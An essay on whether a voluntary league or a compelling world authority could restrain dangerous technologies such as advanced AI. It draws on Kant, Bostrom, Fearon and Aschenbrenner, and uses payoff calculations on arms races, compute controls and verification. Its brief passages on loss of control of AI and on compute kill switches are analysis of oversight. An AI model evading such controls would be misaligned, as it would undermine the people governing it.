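Most laws, such as those against murder, are worth having even when some people break them. With a ban on Szilard's imaginary bomb, however, a handful of violators could cause most of the harm the ban was meant to prevent, so near-universal compliance is not enough. A voluntary federation cannot guarantee more than that, because it has no power over a state that stays out or a member that signs but neglects to police its own laboratories. An authority with the power to compel states could in principle force both to comply.

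The hypothesis requires only that the world move far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition, which does not by itself establish the need for such an authority. Several critics dispute even that requirement. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable over time and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Others argue that many dangerous inventions have technical antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, would make an engineered pathogen less dangerous without any more inspectors. On this view a regulator could even do harm, since a ban broad enough to cover the hazard may also delay the research that would have neutralised it. But an antidote has to arrive in time to help, and Bostrom's bomb would leave almost no time to develop one.

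Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, rejects the argument that global threats require global government, which he thinks rests on little more than repeating the word "global". Separate states can try different responses, and if one fails the others remain. A single authority is vulnerable to groupthink and harder for voters to hold to account. He also thinks a global sovereign with modern technology, convinced that it is saving humanity, would endanger humanity's future more than separate states do. Lerner is right that many independent attempts are an advantage when one country's success helps the rest, as in deflecting an asteroid. But when one country's failure harms everyone, each additional attempt adds another chance of disaster.

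### Ten states and one authority

A simple calculation supports the argument for compulsion. Suppose that ten states could build a forbidden technology, and that each has a 99% chance of complying with the ban in any given year, whatever the others do and whatever happened before. The chance that all ten comply for one year is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The chance that they all comply for ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even when each state is very reliable, at least one breach in a decade is therefore more likely than not.

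Suppose instead that a world authority prevents all breaches, but that each year there is a 2% chance that some faction captures it and turns its powers to private ends. The chance of capture within ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is much lower than the federation's 63% chance of a breach, which looks like a strong case for the authority.

All the probabilities in this comparison are assumptions, and small changes in them reverse the result. If each state's probability of complying were 99.8% instead of 99%, the federation's ten-year risk would also be about 18%. Nobody can measure the reliability of governments precisely enough to tell 99% from 99.8%.

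A breach also may not lead to catastrophe, because other states may discover a forbidden programme and stop it, or the programme may fail. If only one breach in ten ended in disaster, the federation's ten-year risk of disaster would be about 10%, below the authority's risk of capture. The calculation also assumes that the authority prevents every breach. If it only raised each state's yearly compliance to 99.9%, the chance of either a breach or a capture within ten years would be about 26%.

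The least realistic assumption is that states act independently. They watch one another, and the same war or technical discovery may tempt several of them to defect at once. If all ten always complied or defected together, the chance of ten years without a defection would be about 90% rather than 37%, but any defection would involve all of them. The number of capable parties may also change. With a hundred instead of ten, the chance that all of them comply is only 37% in the first year. If a technology becomes cheaper every year, more parties can acquire it, which strengthens the case for compulsion unless the authority also finds it harder to monitor so many.

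The calculation counts a breach and a capture as one failure each, though their effects may differ greatly in how long they last. States can repair a federation after a breach that they survive. A captured world authority would have no outside opponent and might last for generations. An authority that looks safe over ten years can still be very unsafe over a century, because a 2% chance of capture each year adds up to about 87% over that time. A breach that kills most of humanity is also permanent, so neither side can win the argument by pointing to the other's worst case.

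### Reaching a world republic without conquest

Even if an authority were worth the risk, somebody would have to create it, and Kant forbids the strong to impose it, though that would be the most direct way. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Bess (2022) proposes a gradual route from the United Nations to a mature system of global government in about 2150. He thinks efforts to control climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI have all failed because each nation fends for itself.

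States would first make modest agreements, such as treaties against destabilising weapons, government oversight of synthetic biology and joint research on the safety of AI. They would then reform the United Nations over several decades. Bess wants a Security Council that better reflects economic and military power, weighted voting in the other institutions, and a system in which democracies and dictatorships can work together. By the end, the UN would have sanctions and collective military forces strong enough to deal with states that cheat. National governments would still run most daily affairs and would hand over only global matters, including military security and dangerous technologies.

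Bess's main evidence that such a change is possible is western Europe, where countries that had fought a devastating war formed a partial union by signing the Maastricht Treaty four decades later. He adds that states would benefit well before 2150, because each new measure reduces some of the danger. That holds for climate change, where every tonne of carbon avoided helps, but less so for a pathogen that one outsider can release, because most of the benefit comes only once every capable state is covered.

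Bess's timetable is the larger difficulty. He expected general-purpose machines to match a broad range of human abilities in three to five decades, and he admits that humanity may reach 2150 with roughly the institutions it has now. If the machines come sooner, his final stage will not help against the first dangerous ones. His early measures do not depend on the date, and a voluntary federation could carry out most of them.

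The Security Council veto is a problem for any attempt to create an authority that can compel states through the United Nations. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen, who observed when the UN was founded that the veto places the Council's five permanent members above UN law. All five now have nuclear weapons. A stronger Council that kept the veto could compel every state except those with the greatest power to do harm. Removing the veto would need the consent of all five, who would then be subject to the Council's authority themselves.

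Koenig-Archibugi asks the prior question of whether a democratic world state is feasible. His "universal republic" is a state that can make binding rules on important matters, enforce them and raise taxes. Its citizens choose its officials in free elections, and it is open to every population that wants to join on those terms. It is also federal, so lower levels of government make most decisions. It differs from Kant's state of states because citizens deal with it directly as well as through their national governments. It need not include everyone from the start, but it must be strong enough to protect its citizens from outsiders.

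He divides feasibility into viability, meaning the state would have a reasonable chance of lasting and working as intended, and achievability, meaning there is a path to it from the present. To test viability, he builds statistical models of how long democracies survive, using geographical, economic, cultural and social data on most countries over 120 years. The models use lasso, a machine-learning technique that selects the variables most useful for prediction. He then enters the values for the whole world, as if it were one very large and diverse country, to estimate how long its democracy would last. To test achievability, he uses a second simulation, opinion surveys, and evidence on how states design and fund international organisations.

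Koenig-Archibugi concludes that the universal republic is viable and achievable enough to be "deliberation-worthy", meaning that people should seriously consider it, though he does not claim that it is likely. His result helps answer those who dismiss the idea because the world is too big, too poor or too divided, since his models can account for these differences of degree. They cannot so easily account for differences of kind. For example, a world state would have no foreign neighbours, unlike every country in the historical record. The models also do not test whether a world state could find hidden laboratories, which is a separate question from whether its elections would survive.

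### "A soulless despotism"

Kant warns twice about a world state. In 1793 he writes that constant war must eventually drive states into a common constitution, unless such a peace is even more dangerous to freedom because it leads to "the most fearful despotism", as he says has happened more than once with states that grew too large. In that case they must settle for a federation. In 1795 he argues that even war among separate states is better than one power outgrowing and absorbing the rest, because laws lose their force as the range of government expands, and a "soulless despotism", after destroying "the seed of good", finally decays into anarchy.

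A distant government raises the fear that it will be too weak to enforce its laws or protect people from one another, and also the fear that it will oppress them. Kant connects the two by arguing that weak law leads to despotism, which then declines into anarchy. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas have replied that his view of what a large state can govern reflects the limited experience of the eighteenth century. Telephones, satellites and computers do reduce the worry about weakness, but they make despotism a more serious danger, since the rule of a despot who can see everywhere need not decline into anarchy.

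Scholars disagree about which kind of world state Kant was warning against. Kleingeld thinks he objects only to one created by violence. Arthur Ripstein reads the passage on soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. If they are right, Kant's warning would not apply to a world republic that states entered freely.

Fang disagrees with both in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (*Kantian Review*, 2024). Kant conceded that most states began in violence but thought they could reform themselves into republics. Whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now, not how it arose. Fang adds that "universal monarchy" in eighteenth-century usage could mean any supreme power entitled to interfere in the affairs of all states, whatever its form of government. On Fang's reading, even a voluntary, republican world state would be in greater danger of despotism than a single country,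 though it would not necessarily be despotic.

The 1795 text describes a conquest, which favours Kleingeld and Ripstein. But the reason Kant gives there concerns the range of government and would apply equally to a large state that everyone had joined willingly. In the 1793 passage, Kant does mention states that try to subjugate one another, but their wars drive them towards a common constitution, and he illustrates the danger of despotism with states that have grown too large. Fang therefore has the better account of what worried Kant, even if Kleingeld is right that Kant's immediate target was a conqueror.

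Fang also explains why size should endanger freedom, which Kant barely does. Kant thought nobody could find a ruler immune to the corruption of power, and he placed his hope in a public that discusses politics openly. A ruler who can foresee general opposition to an unjust law will hesitate to announce it. People join the discussion partly from love of honour and partly because they understand that policy affects their interests. In a world state, Fang argues, decisions would be so remote and abstract that few people would notice any effect on their lives. He cites a review of research on municipalities that found people in larger communities participate less. Lively local politics would not help much, because a local assembly that owes all its powers to the supreme authority cannot restrain that authority.

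His second argument is that a world state would have no outside rivals, and so would lack one reason for restraint. Kant believed the danger of war moderates despotism, because a state needs wealth to be strong and cannot become wealthy without allowing its people some freedom.

Neither argument is decisive. Extrapolating from towns to the whole planet is a large leap, and India, which now has more people than the entire world had in Kant's time, has held competitive elections for most of its independent history. People do follow remote decisions when the stakes are obvious, as they are with nuclear weapons. The argument from rivals is stronger, and it is hard to rebut with Koenig-Archibugi's data, which come from countries that have neighbours. But anyone who relies on it has to accept rivalry and the threat of war as the means of keeping governments moderate, which is dangerous when states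 have nuclear weapons.

### Whose freedom is at stake

People who say that a world authority would take away too much freedom may mean the freedom of states or the freedom of citizens. One can grow while the other shrinks. A dictatorship that has to open its military laboratories to foreign inspectors loses some of its freedom as a state, but its subjects lose none of theirs and may be safer. A democracy could keep its independence and use it to spy on its own people. Mikalsen argues that a state's independence matters for the sake of the persons whose rights it secures, which is why the two freedoms normally go together. When a state does not secure those rights, its independence matters much less.

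Inspection burdens states more than citizens. A government that admits inspectors gives up secrecy and some control over its territory, and it may expose military or commercial secrets. The individuals affected are mainly those who work at the inspected sites. How far inspectors must go depends on the technology. Bess points out that nuclear weapons are fairly easy to locate because they need rare materials and large industrial plants and leave a radioactive signature. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a limited number of sites. He expects synthetic biology and advanced AI to be much easier to make and hide, in many laboratories and by many kinds of people.

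When the dangerous act could take place in any garage, the authority has to watch people as well as inspect facilities. Bostrom illustrates this with a device that everyone on earth would wear, which would continuously record sound and images and send them to an AI that checks for signs that someone is preparing a crime. If one unwatched country were enough to destroy the rest, no state could opt out. States would lose the freedom to decide how closely to police their own people, and citizens would lose nearly all their privacy. Surveillance would probably also weaken the open criticism that Kant relied on to keep rulers honest, because people who know that the government is monitoring every conversation will be slower to criticise it. This would damage the public discussion that, on Fang's account, a world state needs more than any other state.

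Research and policing may also need different amounts of intrusion at different times. Monitoring companies that sell synthetic DNA intrudes little on ordinary people, and it might be enough while those companies remain the only practical source. An authority that began with this limited power would have a reason to ask for more each time the technology became easier to use. Citizens would have to judge each request without seeing the secret evidence behind it.

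A monopoly on advanced AI would also affect the members' freedom, because they would depend on one supplier for their economies and perhaps for their defence, and none of them could resist it. Koenig-Archibugi cites Kant's remark that in a world republic no individual state would have enough forces to fight the whole, and the monopoly would make that true very quickly. It could also remove the rivalry that makes states hurry, and if the authority shared medicines and other products fairly, most people might notice only the benefits.

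The threat to citizens is greater still. Past rulers needed soldiers who would obey them and subjects who would work and pay taxes, and this dependence gave the governed some bargaining power. A ruler whose machines could fight, work and keep order would need far less cooperation. Kant's idea that wealth requires freedom would then no longer hold, whether or not the ruler had foreign rivals. Keeping states separate does not remove this danger, because national governments with advanced AI could oppress their people by the same means, but it does prevent one bad government from ruling everybody.

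### Dividing sovereignty

The options so far have been a league that cannot compel states and an authority that can. Thomas Pogge, a political philosopher, thinks Kant had to choose between these two because he believed that sovereignty is indivisible. If someone in every state must have the final say on everything, a world authority either has that final say or has no authority. Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, argues that this belief is unsound, and that without it Kant might have preferred an intermediate model. This model would disperse sovereign powers vertically, among levels of government, and horizontally, among separate bodies at the same level. Pogge cites the emerging European Union as an example.

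He had already defended the vertical part in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992) on grounds of human rights. He proposed spreading political authority, and people's patriotic feeling with it, across nested territories from the neighbourhood to the world, with no one level dominant. Applied to technology, this would let a global body license the most dangerous laboratories and the largest computing centres, while nations kept their police, taxes and schools. Horizontal division would separate the inspectors, the judges who hear their accusations, and whoever commands the force.

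Dividing power this way reduces the danger of despotism, because a faction would have to capture several bodies at once. In the earlier calculation, if an oppressor needed two institutions and had an independent 2% chance of capturing each in a given year, the chance of capturing both that year would be one in 2,500. In practice the chances would not be independent, because whoever captured the first institution would use it against the second. Division also protects freedom only if no single body can overpower the others, and the body with the weapons or the advanced AI would be more powerful than the rest combined.

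A federal constitution that the centre could not change alone also answers Fang's point about local politics. He assumes, with Kant, that local governments hold their powers by permission of the supreme authority and so cannot stand up to it. Under such a constitution, they would hold those powers by right. Koenig-Archibugi builds this protection into his universal republic, and he notes that a state does not need a monopoly of lawmaking, coercion and taxation.

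Kant's worry returns when global and national authorities disagree about which of them has the power to decide. For example, the global body might classify a new biological method as dangerous while a national parliament declares it ordinary medicine. A court can decide most such cases, as constitutional courts in federal states do, but its judgment depends on the losing side's willingness to obey. The European Union avoids the hardest version of this question because it has no army and its members may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. It is good evidence that states can share lawmaking, but it offers much less evidence about whether a federation could compel a nuclear power that refuses to obey. Caranti's doubt about sharing the decision to use force applies to that case.

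### A power to halt in many hands

A 2026 proposal addresses this problem for AI by giving the members of an international authority the means to stop it. It starts from the premise that AI able to do the work of a country of highly gifted people could arrive before 2030, which would leave no time for a route like Bess's. States would set up an organisation to concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure, closely watched sites. Researchers could carry out AI research above a set amount of computation only at these sites, and the limit would fall as better algorithms made smaller amounts dangerous. States would use the AI systems for approved purposes, under monitoring, and would share the resulting technologies.

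The organisation would have a strong executive modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under common control in 1952. Member states would appoint the leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could first withdraw its most advanced AI models, then all advanced models, and in the most serious cases part of its general computing power. Heavier penalties would require a larger share of the votes.

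Members would also have powers they could use without the executive. A minority of members could trigger remote switches that disable computing centres; the proposal suggests about 30% as an illustration. States with the military means could also decide on their own to destroy a centre, and the organisation would build its sites far from cities so that such an attack would kill few people. These powers are meant to protect members from a captured executive as well as from a defecting state. They are more direct than anything in Pogge's model or in the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under an international authority.

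The 30% threshold is meant to balance the risk of halting legitimate work against the risk of failing to halt dangerous work. If any one member could switch everything off, a single nervous or malicious government could halt legitimate work. Suppose there are ten members, and each has a 5% chance in any year of wanting a halt for bad reasons, independently of the others. If any one of them could order a halt, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 40% a year. If three had to agree, it would be about 1%. To protect a dangerous project, its sponsors would still need at least eight of the ten members to refuse to act. These probabilities would not hold if members acted together, as three close allies might.

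Member states would lose a great deal of freedom, since they would surrender control of what may become their most valuable industry. In exchange, they would share in the power to stop everyone else, which an ordinary world government would not give them. Citizens would gain some protection from a world despot but little from their own governments. A government's use of AI against its citizens might count as an approved purpose unless the rules excluded it. The monitoring would be milder than Bostrom's wearable recorder because it would cover the use of AI rather than all of private life, but that difference would shrink if most people did most of their reading, writing and talking with the help of AI.

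The design is weakest in how it recruits its first members and in its use of force as a last resort. Under the proposal, willing states, perhaps led by France and Britain, would press reluctant powers to join by announcing in advance roughly where they would intervene against a dangerous AI programme. Their measures would rise from trade restrictions through sabotage to missile strikes on data centres. The proposal's defence is that the announcement only warns others of what a frightened state would do anyway. Kant allowed a threatened state to act first while the state of nature lasts, but he did not allow anyone to use that threat to force a people into a union. Members of an authority that began this way would also learn that its law is made by threatening attack.

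The right of a single state to bomb a computing centre has a similar defect. It is a real check on a captured authority, but only for countries that have missiles and can survive retaliation. A small member would have only its vote towards the 30%. Each state with missiles would also decide for itself whether the authority had gone bad, with no judge above it, which is the condition Kant wanted states to leave.

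## The case that rivalry between states defeats both

A league of free states and an authority with power over them both need governments to keep supporting them. Sceptics expect governments to withdraw that support as soon as a technology offers one state a decisive lead. Part of their case is an old argument that applies to all treaties. The rest concerns technologies that could shift power so quickly that a government would be foolish to trust a rival's promise, and AI has become the main example.

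### What a league rests on

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right* (1820), agreed with Kant that states ought to keep their treaties. But he objected that this remains only an "ought", because no power stands above states and each decides for itself whether to comply. In section 333 he applied this objection to Kant's league. A league that settled every dispute would need its members to agree, for moral, religious or other reasons. Their agreement would always depend on each state's sovereign will, so it would last only as long as every member wanted it to.

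Kant had admitted much of this when he made his league revocable and warned that hostility might break out again, but Hegel expects worse of governments. He writes that when states cannot reconcile their wills, only war can settle the matter. He adds that a state will act on the idea of a danger from its neighbour, after guessing at intentions and calculating probabilities, before it suffers any actual injury. *Hegel's Homage to Kant's Perpetual Peace* (2009) argues that this criticism presupposes Hegel's rejection of Kant's moral point of view. Kant thinks the duty to seek peace binds governments even where no institution upholds it, while Hegel looks for right in institutions that already work.

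A contingent agreement can last for generations if its members keep finding it useful, so Hegel gives no reason to expect any particular treaty to fail. But he does rule out a guarantee that it will last, which is a serious problem when a single defector can cause a catastrophe.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the more ambitious plan for a world government. In a 1949 essay on what he called the illusion of world government, he argued that institutions cannot create the community they need to work. He makes the same point in *World Community and World Government*, which the magazine *Providence* republished in 2021, where he says governments can perfect a community but cannot create one. Communities grow out of mutual trust and bonds such as a common language, and Niebuhr thought the world had only minimal bases for one. Without such bonds, a world parliament could pass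 laws, but the outvoted countries would see no reason to obey them.

Niebuhr wanted states to extend the bases of community they already had. If governments can perfect a community, a modest institution may also strengthen a weak one. But he did not think fear of destruction would build community. He observed in 1949 that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but not out of fear of one another. The six countries that pooled their coal and steel in 1952 fit this pattern, since they feared the Soviet Union as well as another war among themselves. A pathogen or an uncontrollable AI might serve as a common enemy, but only if governments fear it more than they fear the rival who may be building it.

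### Why racing pays whatever the other state does

Hegel and Niebuhr do not make clear why two governments that both want restraint would fail to achieve it. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose that states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or race to develop it. The numbers below show the value of each outcome to each state.

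| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

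Trust does not solve the problem. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, A's expected payoff is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from racing and 4p from restraint. A therefore gains 2 − p by racing, which is still 1 when A is certain that B will show restraint. Trust would matter with different payoffs, as in an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

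Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile, because governments usually deal with each other more than once. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A state that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that, while a state that keeps it gets 4 every time. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, keeping the agreement is worth 8 and breaking it is worth 7. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. The prisoner's dilemma therefore does not prove that cooperation must fail. It is most dangerous when the winner of one round can prevent the loser from responding in the next, which is why sceptics emphasise breakout.

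### A promise that nobody can believe

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which two states both prefer a bargain to war but cannot credibly promise to keep it. A technology that will soon shift power can create this problem even between governments that understand each other's position perfectly.

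Suppose A and B are equally strong and share an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war would cost each 10, and the winner would take all the income still to come. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning and can expect 50 − 10, or 40. An even split without war would give each 50, so both prefer it.

Now suppose that after one year A will have a technology that raises its chance of winning to 90%. With 90 of the income still to come, A could then expect 81 − 10, or 71, from a war, but only 45 from an even split. Whatever A promised earlier, it will have reason to demand at least 71, which leaves B at most 19. Even if A gives B all of the first year's income as compensation, B gets at most 29. B can expect 40 by attacking at once, so it attacks, and both lose the even split that would have given them 50 each.

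Even if B believes that A's leaders intend to keep their word, it has to consider what they, or their successors, will have reason to do once A is stronger. An agreement to limit the technology itself has the same problem, because each state must trust the other not to resume work in secret and gain an advantage that makes the terms worthless.

Powell (2006) warns that the absence of a common authority cannot by itself explain why some bargains between states collapse and others hold, because states never have one. Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic mechanism common to Fearon's various commitment problems, including preventive war. This improves on Hegel's argument because it identifies the agreements most at risk. States whose relative strength changes slowly can adjust the terms as they go.

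Fearon's other main explanation is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia would have given them even if it were bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than Russia supposed. They were willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

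A government with an advanced AI programme could face the same difficulty. If it keeps quiet, rivals may imagine the worst, but if it proves what its systems can do, it may show them what to steal or attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, especially because of the commitment problem.

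### Aschenbrenner on breakout

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no early treaty on superintelligence would hold. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligent systems could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, perhaps even of months, could be as decisive. It would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Any state in a close race would therefore be tempted to break an agreement, and would fear that others were about to.

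Aschenbrenner contrasts limits on AI with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither a crash programme by one of them nor a few bombs built by a third country could overturn the balance. A world without nuclear weapons would be less stable in this respect, because a state that secretly rebuilt some could threaten everyone else. He thinks AI limits would have the same weakness if a few months' work could give a treaty-breaker an overwhelming advantage. This part of his argument is strong because it explains why a strict treaty can be more fragile than a modest one.

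He still supports some cooperation. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years, use some of that time to work on safety, and then offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on its spread.

But by Aschenbrenner's account, that lead would let the United States overpower China. China would have to trust an American promise after losing the means to punish a breach, so it would do better to act before the lead became decisive. He acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". His plan therefore has the same commitment problem as the treaties he dismisses.

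### Inspections, interests and the fear of being second

Later sceptics give more weight to ordinary obstacles, especially the difficulty of inspection. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the RAND Corporation commissioned this collection of papers.

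Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station and learn little about the host country's conventional forces, but to inspect an advanced AI model they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the government's plans for using it. An inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would expose secrets that even states that comply want to protect.

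Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a narrower kind of cooperation, in which a cartel of leading states and companies would make military AI easier to recognise by requiring digital watermarks, separate hardware or other distinguishing features. Other states would have to follow these rules to receive military AI or security guarantees from the members. The scheme might reduce suspicion about which systems are weapons, but it would not by itself limit how powerful those systems became. It would also be far from Kant's federation, because its powerful members would set stricter rules for outsiders than for themselves.

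Chatham House, a research institute in London, finds further obstacles in what governments want. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many other countries care more about obtaining AI than restraining it.

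Governments that want controls often lack the means to apply them. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which is less than major laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House. Chatham House concludes that binding coordination is difficult, if not impossible, under these conditions. Durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, when the political harm of doing nothing outweighs the burden of coordinating.

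A crisis could plausibly push states into an agreement, but it is dangerous to count on that. A limited accident might frighten governments into cooperating. If the crisis began with one state's breakout, however, the others could conclude that they had restrained themselves for too long.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks a crisis over Taiwan is closer than most experts assume. Writing in June 2026, he saw little sign of an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China, and he doubted that the previous month's summit in Beijing had reassured President Xi Jinping. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He compares the American lead to the US monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. China might respond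 by seizing control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it access to the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Like state B in the earlier example, it would be moving before its rival could use a growing advantage.

Ferguson nevertheless wants the two countries to negotiate at once. The Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He proposes that they use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also argues that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race, because it already spends more on interest than on defence.

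This is a better explanation of why China should want a deal than of why the United States should offer one while it is ahead. Ferguson's best evidence for an American offer is that the lead may be brief, since Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. If the United States expects to lose its lead anyway, it gives up less by trading that lead for limits.

### Replies to the sceptics

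Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power as much as the breakout argument requires. In the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI will not let one state reliably disarm a nuclear rival that has prepared its forces well. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or deliver its weapons by other means. North Korea, with a tiny economy, already deters far richer countries from invading. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly predicts that an attempt to disable an arsenal with miniature drones could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

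This is the most important reply, because a smaller shift in power means a smaller commitment problem. A nuclear state that discovered a breach could still defend itself and would have less reason to strike first. But the reply is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. It also depends on leaders believing it. As Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect the technology to do, so an exaggerated fear of a rival's AI can be as dangerous as a justified one.

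The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that neither deterrence nor trust can stop a winner-takes-all race, and that states must restructure the game. One way is better verification. Miles Brundage thinks it is feasible to check the most advanced AI systems, though he concedes that nobody could check every system. The most advanced ones need many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and each chip can perform only a finite number of calculations per second. A country could therefore show how it had used most of its computing power and keep the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", acceptably small.

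Inspectors could deter racing without catching every cheat. Suppose other states would impose a penalty of 3 on any state they caught racing. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.6, and racing is still the better choice whatever the other state does. With a 50% chance, the expected penalty is 1.5, so racing alone is worth 3.5, less than the 4 from joint restraint. Each state would then keep the agreement if it were confident enough that the other would. Brundage suggests penalties such as tariffs, an end to chip exports and, in extreme cases, military action by complying states.

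Counting chips would also expose fewer secrets than examining a model's code, which partly answers Vaynman and Volpe. But it would reveal less about the model's purpose, and better algorithms might let a cheating state succeed with a small hidden supply of chips. Brundage adds that past arms agreements took years of research and negotiation, and that governments may not have that long before AI becomes much more capable.

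States have another reason for restraint, because losing control of AI would threaten the winner of a race as well as the loser. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published by AI Frontiers, describes a "Manhattan Trap", in which a race to superintelligence could provoke conflict between great powers, make loss of control more likely and undermine the democracy that the racers hoped to defend. Suppose that racing alone in the earlier game also carried a chance of disaster that would leave both states with nothing. If that chance were above 20%, racing alone would be worth less than 4, and a state would do better to match its rival's restraint.

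Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but concludes that the leading state needs a longer lead, so that it can slow down at critical moments. The lead would help only if the state did slow down, and the rival state, seeing the gap grow, would have more reason to cut corners or attack. Two governments that agree there is a danger may also disagree about how likely it is, and the more optimistic one may be willing to continue.

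### Impossible, unlikely soon, or unsafe to rely on

Sceptics may mean that cooperation is impossible, unlikely soon, or unsafe to rely on. To show that it is impossible, they would need to identify an obstacle that no change in interests, institutions or technology could remove. Hegel establishes only that agreements are uncertain, and a prisoner's dilemma is not such an obstacle because penalties can change its payoffs. Vaynman and Volpe come closest, since they consider the barriers to controlling AI itself insurmountable whatever the political conditions. But their argument depends on how much inspectors would have to see, which Brundage's method might reduce. Chatham House's forecast of governance after a crisis also assumes that states could cooperate if they wanted to badly enough.

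The evidence that states are unlikely to cooperate soon is much better, because the obstacles that Chatham House describes need to last only a few years for that prediction to be right. Delay matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, which states have already lived with for decades. An agreement on AI could come too late, as could the last stage of Bess's plan.

An agreement can be unsafe to rely on even when it will probably hold. In the earlier game, with an expected penalty of 1.5 for racing, a state does better by restraining itself whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. That assumes being left behind is worth 0. If being left behind meant conquest, and the state valued that at −20, the state would need to be nearly 98% sure that its rival would restrain itself. The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Fearon about what a lead in AI would allow a state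 to do therefore matters more here than any general view about whether governments keep their word.

A state that cannot safely rely on an agreement can still sign one. It can accept limits, insist on inspection, protect its laboratories and prepare to respond if another member cheats. But some of these preparations look like cheating. For example, a reserve of advanced chips that would let a state catch up after another member's breakout would also help it attempt its own.

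## The objection that pessimism about cooperation fulfils itself

Many people who predict that governments will not cooperate over AI are writing for those governments. A government that believes the forecast prepares for a race, and its preparations give other governments a reason to race too. The forecast then helps to cause the failure, so the failure is poor evidence that the forecasters understood states correctly. Kant made an early version of this objection in 1795. Whether it applies to a particular technology depends on what governments gain and lose by trusting one another.

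### Politicians who appeal to human nature

Kant's version of the objection is in the first appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*. He argues there against a "practical man" who admits that people should seek peace but claims to know in advance that they will never will what it requires. Kant concedes that it is not enough for each person to want to live under law, because they must all will it together, and no individual can bring that about. He also concedes that in practice a state begins with force, and that a founder who has gathered a people by force will probably not let them write the laws.

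Kant objects to how some politicians use such facts. What he calls a "moral politician" chooses political principles that are consistent with morality. When he finds a defect in his state's constitution or in its relations with other states, he considers it his duty to work out how to correct it. He may take his time, since hasty reform can destroy a working legal order before there is a better one to replace it. A "political moralist" instead shapes his morality to suit the statesman's advantage. He excuses violations of right by claiming that human nature is incapable of the good, and so he "only makes reform impossible".

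One of the maxims Kant attributes to these politicians is to deny guilt. A ruler who has conquered a neighbour blames human nature, and says the neighbour would have attacked if he had not struck first. Pessimism is only an excuse here, because a ruler who wanted the territory would have taken it whatever he thought of human nature.

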